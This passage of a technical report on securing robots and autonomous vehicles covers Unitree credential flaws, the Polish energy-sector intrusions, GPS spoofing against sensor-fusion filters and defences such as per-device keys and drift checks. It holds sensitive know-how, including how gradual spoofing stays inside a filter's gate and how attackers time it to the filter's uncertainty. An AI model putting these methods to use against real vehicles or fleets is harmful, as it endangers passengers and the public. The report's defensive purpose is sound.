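Unitree, a Chinese company, built the same encryption keys into several of its four-legged and humanoid robots, which used them to check who was setting up their Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. Andreas Makris published the keys in July 2025, and in September he and Finisterre showed that anyone in Bluetooth range could use them to take full control of a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The attack also relied on a second flaw, which was that the robot ran commands hidden in the Wi-Fi details it received.

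Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots nearby and infect them too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues confirmed that all G1 humanoids used the same Bluetooth keys. Unitree said on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* reports two related faults in Unitree's Go2: a fixed password for remote administration and weak checks on which account owned a robot. An attacker could take over a robot's account or remove its rightful owner.

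In 2026 Olivier Laflamme found a different fault in the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. An attacker needed the key for a particular robot, but Unitree's cloud service would send that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, because it never checked whether the account owned the robot (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Giving each robot its own key therefore helps little if the server doesn't check ownership before sending it.

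Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a software update on 1 September should block the rest of the attack, though Laflamme had not tested the update. He had shown the attack spreading only between two robots in one room, so how far it would spread in practice is unknown.

Some robots require no credential. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes an INCIBE advisory about the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch its cameras or trigger its emergency stop without logging in, and the advisory listed no fix. The disclosure database launched in December 2026 lists 255 robot-specific flaws, and attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user.

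These findings are a poor guide to which manufacturers are safest. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) found that security varies widely between manufacturers. It describes one platform with no disclosed flaws, but also no published audit and no public details of how it manages keys. A buyer should ask for an audit and key management details before taking a lack of disclosed flaws as evidence of security.

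### Default passwords in Polish power plants

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck many Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the attacks as coordinated. SecurityWeek reports that the targeted facilities had firewalls exposed to the internet with default credentials and no second login step.

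The attackers also used default credentials to get further into the plants, according to a CISA alert carried by Manufacturing Business Technology. They reached operators' screens and remote terminal units, which pass measurements and commands between a site's equipment and a distant control room. An intruder with full control of such a unit can send commands to the equipment connected to it. In Poland the attackers' aim was destruction, and CERT Polska's report analyses two data-wiping programs they used.

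CISA told operators to change default passwords immediately and to require their suppliers to do the same. Putting that requirement in a contract is useful because the company that installs a control system often isn't the one that runs it. Changing passwords quickly also matters. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers were trying to collect credentials between March and July, and a password stolen in July would still work in December unless someone had changed it.

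Changing a device's password doesn't limit who can try to log in. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a mobile router at a wind farm that met all the grid operator's requirements and no longer used its default password. But the requirements did not cover the router's administration page, which was reachable from a network behind the firewall that the attackers had compromised.

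### Fifty robotaxis on one street

In July 2025, 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymo robotaxis to the same dead-end street at the same time. Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, organised the prank and revealed it in October, according to Bedigan (2025) in *Road to nowhere*. He chose what he called the city's longest dead-end street (SFist, 2025). The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning (Fortune, 2026). Bedigan says the shutdown affected only the immediate area.

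Each of the 50 people ordered one car through a valid account, without stealing a credential or exceeding their rights, so a limit of one car per account would have let every order through. Waymo would have needed to limit the number of cars going to one street. A concert can produce the same pattern of orders, so the limit should depend on how many cars the street can hold, and the company could send later customers to a nearby pickup point.

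### Keys in hardware and proof of software

The secure chip recommended earlier for signing readings can also handle logins. The server sends the robot an unpredictable number, and the robot signs it with its own private key. The cloud stores only the public key, so it can't give a secret to the wrong customer the way Unitree's service did.

A trusted execution environment, described in DJI's *Drone Security White Paper*, is an alternative to a separate chip. It is a protected part of a processor, isolated from ordinary software. With either design, malicious software on the robot may still be able to request signatures, but only until the company cleans the robot or switches it off.

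The server can therefore also demand proof of which software the robot started. The chip holds a value, *r*, which is zero when the robot powers on. Before each program starts, the chip updates the value:

*r*ₙₑ𝓌 = *H*(*r*ₒₗ𝒹, *H*(program)).

*H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of a program changes its fingerprint and every later value of *r*. The chip signs the final *r* together with a new number from the server. The server then compares this *r* with the value the approved programs would produce.

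A server that required this proof from each vacuum would reject a laptop using a copied token. But a vacuum running approved software could still read other people's data if the vacuum's permissions were too broad. The proof also covers only what the robot loaded at startup. If an attacker exploits a bug in an approved program an hour later, *r* doesn't change, so the company still needs to restrict what a genuine robot can do.

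### Separate rights to report and to act

The delivery robot needs permission to send its own readings and receive its own commands, but not to send commands to anything. The table shows a workable way to divide permissions across the whole service.

| Credential holder | May report | May request |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 17 | Robot 17's readings | Nothing |
| Inference service | Nothing | Routes, and lid openings that still need approval |
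| Customer's app | The code shown on the robot | Opening for that customer's order |
| Technician | Repair results for one robot | Maintenance actions on that robot during one shift |

With these limits, someone who steals robot 17's credential can't directly open a lid. They can still falsely report that robot 17 is at the customer's door, and the model may then use its own valid credential to request that the lid be opened. The server would receive a properly authorised request based on a false reading. To prevent this, the approval has to depend on something other than the robot's own readings.

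### Limits for each device

One rule can cover 1,000 robots. The broker can take each robot's name from its certificate and insert it into a rule that a device may publish only to its own readings topic and read only from its own commands topic. The broker should refuse any request that covers several devices. SharkNinja could fix its vacuums without updating their software because the faulty rule was in the cloud.

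Some services need access to the whole fleet, so their credentials are more dangerous than any robot's. If the example company's 20,000 daily deliveries are spread evenly over 14 hours, the service that opens its robots' lids handles about 24 a minute. With a cap of 60 a minute, a thief who had the service's credential and could get past the approval check would need almost 17 minutes to open all 1,000 lids. Without a cap, it might take seconds. The company would have to raise the cap for busy periods, and the cap helps only if somebody responds to the alarm within those 17 minutes.

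### Fresh approval for dangerous actions

Logging in at 9:00 shouldn't give a robot permission to open its lid at 15:00. The server should approve each opening separately, after the customer enters the code described earlier. The approval should name the robot and the order, expire after perhaps 30 seconds, and include an unpredictable number that the lock has just supplied. The server signs the approval with a key that neither the robot nor the inference service holds.

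The lock's own controller should check the approval. If the robot's main computer checks it instead, malicious software on that computer can skip the check and open the lock. A thief can't reuse an old approval or redirect it to another robot.

Fresh approval adds a delay and requires a connection. This is acceptable for opening a lid, since the customer can wait a few seconds, but not for braking. A robot has to be able to stop without contacting a server. Limits on how the model can move the motors belong on the robot.

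### Revocation and replacement

When a robot disappears, the company has to revoke its credential by telling every server to reject it. Closing existing connections is just as important, because a server that checks a credential only at login may leave a thief connected for days after the company has revoked it. DJI's incomplete first update shows how easily a change can fail to reach one group of servers.

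If 1,000 robots share a key, revoking it locks out all of them, so a company may hesitate to revoke it even when it knows that someone has stolen it. Giving each robot its own key means the company loses contact with only one robot when it revokes a stolen key.

The replacement credential also has to reach the right device. If a thief has the robot's only key, a new key sent to whoever presents the old one may go to the thief. Manufacturers can avoid this by giving the robot a second key, stored in the chip and used only to request new credentials. Otherwise a technician has to visit each robot. At 30 minutes each, replacing the credentials of 1,000 robots would take 500 hours.

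### Exposure in device-hours

A simple way to compare credentials is to multiply the number of devices each can reach by the number of hours it stays valid.

| What the token can reach | Valid for 1 hour | Valid for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 device | 1 device-hour | 720 device-hours |
| 7,000 devices | 7,000 device-hours | 5,040,000 device-hours |

Restricting the 30-day token to one device reduces exposure by a factor of 7,000, compared with 720 for shortening its life to an hour. The restriction is also more useful against a fast attacker. Azdoufal listed 6,700 devices in nine minutes, so a one-hour token without that restriction would have given him enough time.

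The Shark researcher says he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, 141 days later. If the 673,816 vacuums that replied to his test had stayed reachable throughout, one certificate would have exposed them for a total of about 2.3 billion device-hours.

Device-hours don't measure how much damage an attacker could do. An hour of access to battery levels counts the same as an hour of access to locks, so a defender should calculate the two separately. The calculation should also use the lifetime of any credential that can obtain new tokens, rather than the lifetime of a single token. If a thief has a certificate that is valid for a year and can use it to request a new token every hour, the exposure for one device is 8,760 device-hours.

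Short lifetimes also make the company depend on the server that issues the tokens. If tokens last an hour and that server goes down, robots will lose access as their tokens expire, and after an hour none will be able to connect.

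## Comparing sensors with one another

A genuine robot with a well-restricted credential still reports a false position if its receiver has accepted a false signal. Comparing that position with data from its other sensors may expose a large jump. Smaller disagreements are harder to judge because every sensor has some normal error, and a careful attacker keeps the false position within that margin.

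### The residual gate

Most vehicles that fuse sensors to find their position use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the position and of how wrong it might be. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that 14 of 18 papers on fused positioning at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used this kind of filter.

The filter first predicts where the robot should be now:

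*xₖ* = *F* *x̂ₖ₋₁*

*Pₖ* = *F* *P̂ₖ₋₁* *Fᵀ* + *Q*

Here *x̂ₖ₋₁* is the previous estimate of position, speed and heading, and *F* carries it forward using the motion sensor. *P̂ₖ₋₁* is the uncertainty of the previous estimate, and *Q* is the uncertainty added as the robot moves. The results, *xₖ* and *Pₖ*, are the predicted state and its uncertainty.

When a reading *zₖ* arrives, the filter computes the residual and the size of residual that ordinary errors would explain:

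*rₖ* = *zₖ* − *Hxₖ*

*Sₖ* = *HPₖHᵀ* + *Rₖ*

The matrix *H* converts the predicted state into the quantity that the sensor measures, and *Rₖ* is the sensor's own expected error. The gate accepts the reading if

*rₖᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ rₖ* ≤ 3.841.

For a single number, the left side is *r*²/*S*. Since *S* is a variance and 3.841 is 1.96 squared, the gate accepts residuals of up to 1.96 standard deviations. That covers 95% of readings that haven't been tampered with. The filter discards readings outside the gate or gives them less weight.

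An accepted reading changes the estimate by a fraction of the residual:

*x̂ₖ* = *xₖ* + *Kₖrₖ*, where *Kₖ* = *PₖHᵀSₖ⁻¹*.

The gain, *Kₖ*, is large when the filter's prediction is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy. The filter then reduces its uncertainty to *P̂ₖ* = *Pₖ* − *KₖHPₖ* and starts again.

Suppose the delivery robot's estimate of its position along the pavement has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and its satellite readings have a standard deviation of 2 metres. Then *S* is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, and the gate rejects any satellite position more than about 4 metres from the prediction. The gain is 0.06, so even an accepted reading 4 metres from the prediction moves the estimate by only 24 cm.

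If the robot's uncertainty about its own position grows to 3 metres, *S* rises to 13 and the gain to 0.69. The gate then accepts a false position 7 metres away, which moves the estimate by 4.8 metres, 20 times as far as the same attacker could move it before the uncertainty grew.

The gate is better for discarding readings than for raising alarms, because with one satellite position a second, it would reject about 180 genuine readings an hour. An operator who wants an alarm needs a higher limit or a test for repeated disagreement.

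### A position that drifts slowly

A gate that checks each reading separately can miss an attack that moves the position gradually, because each accepted reading shifts the estimate towards the false position. With a gain of 0.06, if the false position drifts smoothly at 0.2 metres per second, the estimate follows about 3.4 metres behind. This is within the gate's 4-metre limit, so the gate never rejects the false position.

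The robot can catch this drift by keeping a second track from its wheel and motion sensors alone, and comparing it with the satellite-corrected track over a longer period. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and its wheel sensors err by up to 1% of the distance travelled.

| | Faster drift | Slower drift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the drift | 0.2 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| Time since it began | 60 s | 1,000 s |
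| Distance the robot has travelled | 90 m | 1,500 m |
| Error in the satellite position | 12 m | 10 m |
| Allowance for wheel error | 0.9 m | 15 m |
| Result of the wheel check | Caught | Passes |
| Allowance at a landmark mapped to within 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Result of the landmark check | Caught | Caught |

Adding 5 metres to each allowance for ordinary satellite error changes none of these results.

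The wheel check will never catch the slower drift, because the allowance grows faster than the error. The same is true of any drift below 0.015 metres per second, or 1% of the robot's speed. At that rate, an error of 400 metres would take more than seven hours to build up, and a 900-metre delivery takes ten minutes. The wheel check therefore prevents a thief from making the robot report that it is at the customer's door when it is 400 metres away, but it may not prevent a thief from making it stop at the house next door.

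Sideways errors are larger. If the robot's heading estimate is wrong by 1°, its wheel-based position is off by 26 metres to one side after 1.5 km, so the robot has to allow more error in that direction.

Better motion sensors reduce the amount of disagreement with satellite data that a check must allow for. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up small discrepancies between satellite and motion data and can detect deviations of centimetres in under a minute. A pavement robot with a cheap motion sensor is unlikely to match that performance.

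The wheel check works well against cruder attacks. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes attacks that make a parked vehicle appear to move or a moving one appear to stand still. Comparing the GPS position with the wheel sensors exposes either attack within seconds. According to the paper, attacks that shift the position in many small steps in the same direction are significantly harder to detect.

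### What a landmark adds

A landmark gives the robot a position that doesn't depend on how far it has travelled. If its camera recognises a postbox on the company's map and measures the distance and direction to it, the robot can compute where it is. After 1,000 seconds, the slower drift has put the satellite position off by 10 metres, much more than ordinary errors in the map and the satellite position would explain.

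The robot must recognise the landmark without relying on the position it is checking. If the software looks only for landmarks near the reported position, it may match the wrong front door on a street of identical houses and confirm the false position. The company also has to keep the map up to date. Even then, an attacker could keep the satellite position wrong by about 6 metres without exceeding the allowance, so the robot still needs the customer's code before it opens the lid.

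### How often researchers test attacks against fusion

Sensor fusion defeats many attacks on a single sensor, and it helped defeat Kim and colleagues' first outdoor GPS attack. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging ten-second sequence of false positions against the fusion software in Baidu's Apollo, which combines satellite, lidar and motion data. In 76% of the ten-second periods in a recording of a real drive, no sequence could move the software's position estimate by 0.9 metres, which is enough to take a car off a local road.

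Researchers seldom test attacks against sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their 2025 survey had been tested this way. The other 55 may or may not work against fusion. A defender who reads that an attack fools a lidar 90% of the time therefore also needs to know what the camera detected and whether the vehicle used that data.

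Evidence for claims about defence is also scarce. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 16 proposed a defence that uses several sensors, often without testing it against the attack they had demonstrated. Only seven studied attacks on fusion. Three disturbed one sensor to mislead the combined result, and four attacked several sensors together. Khan and colleagues say the number is small partly because attacking several sensors at once takes synchronised equipment and access to fusion software that companies rarely share.

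### Waiting until the filter is unsure

In the same recording, Shen and colleagues found that the error could exceed 2 metres in 14% of the periods, and that it grew exponentially during those periods. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the gate began rejecting the lidar's correct positions as outliers, so the false satellite position determined the estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

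It happened when the filter's position estimate was already uncertain or the lidar reported low confidence. Either condition makes the filter give more weight to satellite readings, as in the robot example above. When the researchers repeated the search on artificial data without sensor noise, the estimate never moved by more than 7.6 cm.

An attacker can't observe the filter's uncertainty directly but can infer it from how the car behaves. In Shen and colleagues' design, the attacker follows the car while giving it a small, constant position error. If the car barely responds, the filter's uncertainty is low. If the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, the attacker increases the error rapidly before the filter recovers.

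The researchers applied this attack to six recordings of real drives. When the attack could last two minutes, it shifted the estimate far enough to take the car off the road at least 97% of the time, and into the oncoming lane at least 91.3% of the time. On one recording, the full attack produced the off-road shift 98% of the time, compared with 14% for the constant error alone and 10% for the rapid increase alone, without waiting first.

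Those success rates use the best attack settings for each recording, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings on four recordings and tested them on a fifth, average success fell to 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane. That is still high, but the evidence comes from recordings and simulation, not attacks on a real self-driving car. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could track the target to within centimetres. Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software they could obtain, so the result may not apply to other companies' cars.

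They also attacked two simpler filters designed for general robots. Even random false positions took the estimate "off the road" more than 95% of the time. But the filters' ordinary errors were already 1.2 and 1.9 metres, and an error of 0.9 metres counted as a successful attack. The test mainly shows that these filters were too inaccurate to keep a car in its lane, and it is weak evidence of a danger to delivery robots.

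### Later attacks and defences

Later research found other moments when a filter relies too heavily on satellites. *SSD* (2025) examines drones, whose designers usually set the expected errors, *Q* and *R*, before flight and keep them constant. When the drone manoeuvres, the gain can rise, so that a false satellite position shifts the filter's estimate further. An attacker can observe a manoeuvre more easily than a drop in a lidar's confidence.

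An attacker can also make the false position fit the vehicle's movements. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, used a separate motion sensor to estimate what the target's own motion sensor was measuring. They adjusted the false positions to match, and in their experiments the filter could accept them without raising an alarm. The attacker needs accurate, current information about the target's movement, which is easier to get from a device hidden on the vehicle than from a distance.

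For cars, lane markings provide a check that doesn't depend on satellites. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, compared two measurements of the car's distance from the centre of its lane. One came from the fused position and a map, the other from a camera watching the lane markings. They added up the disagreement over time:

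*Cᵢ* = max(0, *Cᵢ₋₁* + |*rᵢ*| − *b*)

Here *rᵢ* is the difference between the two measurements, *b* is the difference the system tolerates, and *Cᵢ* is the running total. The system raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, *τ*. The researchers set *b* to 0.6 metres and *τ* to 0.1 metres. A steady difference of 0.65 metres then triggers an alarm on the third reading, but a steady difference of 0.55 metres never does.

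This check caught the 2020 attack in all 562 test cases, on average before the position was half a metre off, and raised no false alarms on the four drives used to create those cases. The researchers had chosen *b* and *τ* using the same drives, so results from a separate 25 km night drive are useful. There, the check again caught every simulated attack and raised no false alarms in 98 ordinary stretches of road. With 95% confidence, that rules out only a false-alarm rate above about 3% per stretch.

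A second method, which predicted the car's movement from its controls, did little better than guessing. On one route with many turns, its prediction was off by an average of 1.08 metres after a second, and an error of less than half a metre can take a car out of a narrow lane. The same kind of prediction had worked on drones, where the attacks aimed for errors of around 50 metres. A pavement robot trying to detect a 400-metre error is closer to the drone case, so it can use a much cruder check than a car can.

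The lane check switches off where there are no lane markings, such as at junctions. But the attacker can't choose where the filter's estimate becomes uncertain, and only 0.8% of the attack attempts that the researchers analysed succeeded on unmarked stretches.

An attacker who knows about the check could try to stay below its limit. Shen and colleagues calculated that such an attacker could push the car 0.7 metres sideways, or up to 1.29 metres by timing the attack to coincide with a rare, large error in lane detection. They considered this a success for the defence because a car had to move 1.3 metres to leave its lane on their local test roads. But in their 2020 paper they gave that distance as 0.9 metres for a narrow local road, so the check offers less protection there.

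Other checks also use information from outside the filter. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, compared lane positions from a camera and a map, and used the result both to detect the attack and to correct the position estimate. They tested this in simulation and on public driving data. Researchers are still working on how to detect gradual drift. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that existing comparisons with speed, steering and acceleration are useful, but that disagreement that builds up over time could be represented better.

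### When a camera and a lidar disagree

Sensors that detect objects need a different comparison. In what Khan and colleagues call late fusion, the camera and lidar software each draw a box around an object, and the system projects the lidar's box onto the camera image. It treats the two boxes as marking the same object if the area where they overlap, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold. For two equal boxes offset by half their width, the result is one third, so a system with a threshold of one half would treat them as separate objects.

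The designer then has to decide how the robot should respond to an object that only one sensor detects. If either sensor is enough, an attacker who controls the lidar can create a false pedestrian but can't hide a real one that the camera detects. If both must agree, the same attacker can hide a real pedestrian but can't create a false one. A robot deciding whether to brake should usually accept either sensor, because an unnecessary stop is less harmful than a collision. Before opening the lid, it should require every check to agree.

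In early fusion, the system combines raw or lightly processed sensor data before looking for objects. The model can then use weak evidence from both sensors, but there may be no separate camera and lidar results to compare. Zhang and colleagues cite a lidar-only attack in which carefully placed false points dominate the combined result. They also cite a physical object designed to fool the camera and the lidar at the same time.

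Khan and colleagues tested early fusion by adding a picture of a pedestrian to a camera image and matching false points to the lidar data. The model reported a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. This is weak evidence about fusion because they named the model as PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as using lidar alone. The false points may have caused the detection without the picture.

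### Shared causes of failure

Two sensors provide much less protection if the same problem can affect both. Suppose each gives a wrong reading 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 readings. If half of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong about once in 200.

| Shared cause | Example on the delivery robot | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
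| Power | A loose battery connection resets the camera and wheel sensors together | Use separate supplies and record their voltages |
| Clock | False satellite time puts the wrong time on every reading | Time readings with the robot's own clock |
| Network | One overloaded link delays two sensors equally | Compare the readings before they enter the link |
| Weather | Fog hides landmarks from both the camera and a lidar | Include a sensor that works in fog, such as wheel counters |
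| Calibration | The software uses satellite positions to correct the wheel measurements | Calibrate the wheels over a measured distance at the depot |

Calibration can remove the disagreement that a check is meant to find. Suppose the robot regularly adjusts its estimate of wheel size so the wheel distance matches the satellite distance. A forward drift of 0.01 metres per second looks the same as wheels that are 0.67% larger than expected. The software corrects for this, the residual disappears, and the attacker can use the 1% allowance again. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) warns of a similar problem, in which false positions corrupt a vehicle's motion model before the vehicle detects the attack. The robot should limit how far its calibration can change during a trip.

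Bad weather can help an attacker without affecting the satellite signal. Rain and fog make lidar positioning less certain, so the filter gives more weight to satellite positioning. The take-over attack depends on that kind of uncertainty, and an attacker can use weather forecasts to choose when to attempt it.

Two accurate sensors can mislead a system if their data is out of sync. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data in a recorded drive by one second and fed the recording to BEVFusion, a model that combines lidar and camera data. The model put objects in the wrong places and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A car at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres in one second. The timestamp check described earlier would catch the delay.

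Some sensors depend on each other in ways that are easy to miss. A moving car's lidar scan is slightly distorted because the car travels while the laser turns, and some software uses satellite positioning data to correct this. A false satellite position can then distort the lidar data used to check it. A defender can find such links by tracing each sensor's readings back to everything used to produce or correct them, and looking for anything shared by the sensors being compared.

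An intruder in the robot's software is another shared cause. As in the power grid example, an intruder who can change enough readings will escape detection wherever the limit on the residual is set.

### Checks between neighbouring devices

A nearby robot has its own power supply, clock and sensors, so it avoids several of these shared causes. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which vehicles compare their satellite positions, camera or lidar data with their neighbours'. They note that these methods depend on good communication and on whom the vehicles trust.

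Comparing the measured distance between two robots with the distance between their reported positions can expose a simple attack on satellite positioning. If one transmitter sends the same false signals to every receiver in range, the receivers all compute the same position. Suppose robots 17 and 18 use radio signals or their cameras to measure that they are 30 metres apart, but both report the same coordinates. At least one of the positions is false, although a check that only tested whether the positions matched would accept both.

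This comparison only works if there is another device nearby. If 1,000 robots are spread evenly across a city of 100 square kilometres, each has an average of 0.3 others within 100 metres, and about three quarters have none at any given moment. Fixed stations at known locations are more dependable, but someone has to install and maintain them. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* proposes using roadside equipment this way for cars.

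An attacker can also mount a Sybil attack, which means inventing neighbouring devices by creating many false identities and using them to outvote the real ones. If five real robots report that satellite positions in their street are accurate, an attacker with six false identities can report that the positions are all 50 metres off, and the majority will be wrong.

When false identities are in the minority, they can distort an average more than a median. If nine genuine robots report no error and one false robot reports an error of 1,000 metres, the average is 100 metres but the median is zero. The median stays within the range of the genuine reports as long as they outnumber the false ones. Once the attacker has a majority, no formula that treats every report equally can identify which group is genuine.

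Individual certificates make false identities harder to obtain, because the attacker has to steal another robot's key for each one. The server can also require evidence that the robot is physically present, such as a distance measurement from a station at a known location, which an attacker using a copied certificate on a distant laptop can't provide. Even so, a report from a neighbouring robot should never be enough to open a robot's lid or cancel an alarm from its own sensors.

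### One model for every sensor

Some newer vehicles and robots feed all their sensor data into one large model, which outputs a movement or a planned path. The model may learn to ignore a sensor that disagrees with the others, and it might detect patterns that a simple residual would miss. But unless its designers add a separate check, operators can see only how the machine moves, with no residual, no limit to adjust and no record of which sensor the model relied on.

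There is little evidence about how these systems handle conflicting sensor readings. In Lu and colleagues' simulated attacks, using several cameras seemed to help some models, but it didn't seem to help on the real robot arm.

Designers can keep the comparison by running it separately, alongside the model. The delivery robot's wheel and satellite check needs only a few additions and multiplications a second, which a cheap processor can do. The check has to receive the readings before the model combines them, and the model must not be able to switch it off. It can detect that the satellite position has moved 12 metres further than the wheels have travelled, but it won't explain the model's decision.

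## Choosing what the system does when readings are in doubt

If the delivery robot's satellite position has moved 12 metres further than its wheels have travelled, the robot has to respond before anyone can find out why. This response is called its fallback. If the fallback is too permissive, false data can cause an accident, but if it is too cautious, anyone with a traffic cone can stop the robot.

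### Seven possible fallbacks

The same fallback can be safe for one machine and dangerous for another.

| Fallback | Car | Drone | Factory | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with wider margins | Leave a longer gap to the car ahead | Fly further from buildings | Run further below pressure and temperature limits | Keep further from the kerb |
| Drop the doubtful sensor | Find its position from lidar and a map | Hold its height with a pressure sensor | Use a second gauge | Use wheel counts and landmarks |
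| Slow down | Helps in town, risky on a motorway | Works if it can hover, but a fixed-wing drone stalls | Cuts output, and some processes can't run slowly | Safe almost anywhere on a pavement |
| Stop | Safe at the roadside, dangerous in a traffic lane | Means landing, perhaps on someone | Suits a conveyor, but not a reaction that needs constant cooling | Safe on a pavement, dangerous on a crossing |
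| Return | Rarely better than pulling over | Gets it away from people, if it knows where it is | Restores the last settings known to be safe | Gets it out of a jammed street, but the delivery fails |
| Hand over to a person | A remote worker can interpret an odd scene | A pilot can fly by camera while the radio link works | An operator can go and look at the equipment | An employee can look through the camera |
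| Switch to conventional control | Simple software brings it to the roadside | A basic autopilot keeps it level | Fixed rules run the process without AI | A fixed program moves it to the edge of the pavement |

Wider margins need space, and a robot whose position is uncertain by 3 metres can't stay 3 metres from both edges of a 2-metre pavement. Slowing down is often more useful, because braking distance increases with the square of the speed. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but 5 metres from 30 km/h.

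Dropping a sensor helps only if the system drops the right one. In the take-over attack described earlier, the filter rejected the lidar's correct positions and kept the false satellite ones. A robot navigating by its wheels with the 1° heading error considered earlier is a metre off course after 57 metres, so its designers should limit how far it may travel this way.

A person can often resolve a strange situation that software can't, but many machines may need help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco that December. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for human confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests piled up, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. Stanford CIS,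 a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

An attacker could create a similar backlog. Suppose ten employees each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. If interference makes 1,000 robots each ask for help twice an hour, the queue grows by 1,400 requests an hour. After 15 minutes, 350 robots are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 35 minutes. Each robot therefore needs a safe default action for when nobody answers.

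### Stopping a car with a cone

In 2023 members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. They did this dozens of times in a few months. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one car flashing its lights and staying where it was. A car would normally stay there until someone removed the cone.

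Neither Waymo nor Cruise, the other company running the taxis, told reporters why a cone stopped the cars. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, attributes it to software that treats the cone as roadworks the car can't pass. If that is right, the sensors correctly detected a cone in front of the car, and the protesters were exploiting the rule that made it stop.

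Wan, Shen and colleagues had already found similar weaknesses in open-source driving software in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022). They generated thousands of scenes containing objects that should not have changed the car's decision, such as cardboard boxes beside the road, and found nine flaws in three planning programs. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in other ways, and one could cause an emergency stop. They used simulation and recorded sensor data, so their results don't show how commercial robotaxis would behave.

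One flaw came from a safety margin in Baidu's Apollo software, which kept the car 40 cm away from stationary obstacles on either side, even if they were outside the lane. If a lane is 2.8 metres wide and has a box just beyond each edge, the software subtracts 80 cm, leaving 2 metres of usable width. That is too narrow for a car 2.11 metres wide, so the software treats the lane as blocked. A designer could keep the full margin at normal speed but let the car creep past with 20 cm on each side. The usable width would then be 2.4 metres, enough for the car.

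In Denver, police have linked one man to attacks on Waymo cars since the service opened there in September 2026. He allegedly stopped his car in front of them, put cones around them and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports more than 30 attacks, but the police report it quotes gives "approximately 30 recorded incidents". At least one car had a passenger, who told reporters he felt safe inside, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

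Reports of the cost differ. Attack of the Fanboy gives a total of about $2,000 so far, or roughly $67 an incident. Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to between $24,000 and $60,000 for 30 incidents. Waymo also lost the use of each car while someone cleaned it.

Denver prosecutors initially declined to charge a man for egging Waymo's robotaxis because the eggs had caused no damage. Officials were still considering whether he had committed a crime when *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) was published on 3 December. San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with vandalising Waymos in 2025, but they alleged physical damage, including more than $400 in three of the four counts (CBS News, *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*). A company can't assume that the law will deter somebody who makes its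 cars stop without damaging them.

### Passengers in a stopped car

A stopping rule can also leave passengers unable to get away from an attacker. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a January 2026 incident in San Francisco in which a man punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and threatened to kill the three people inside. Waymo's support staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes the man moved far enough away for the car to leave.

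In May two men attacked another Waymo in the city. One stopped the car by holding its front bumper, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*. Support staff refused to move the car because it was blocked. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the passenger was trapped for about ten minutes and couldn't sound the horn. The attackers shattered the windscreen in front of him.

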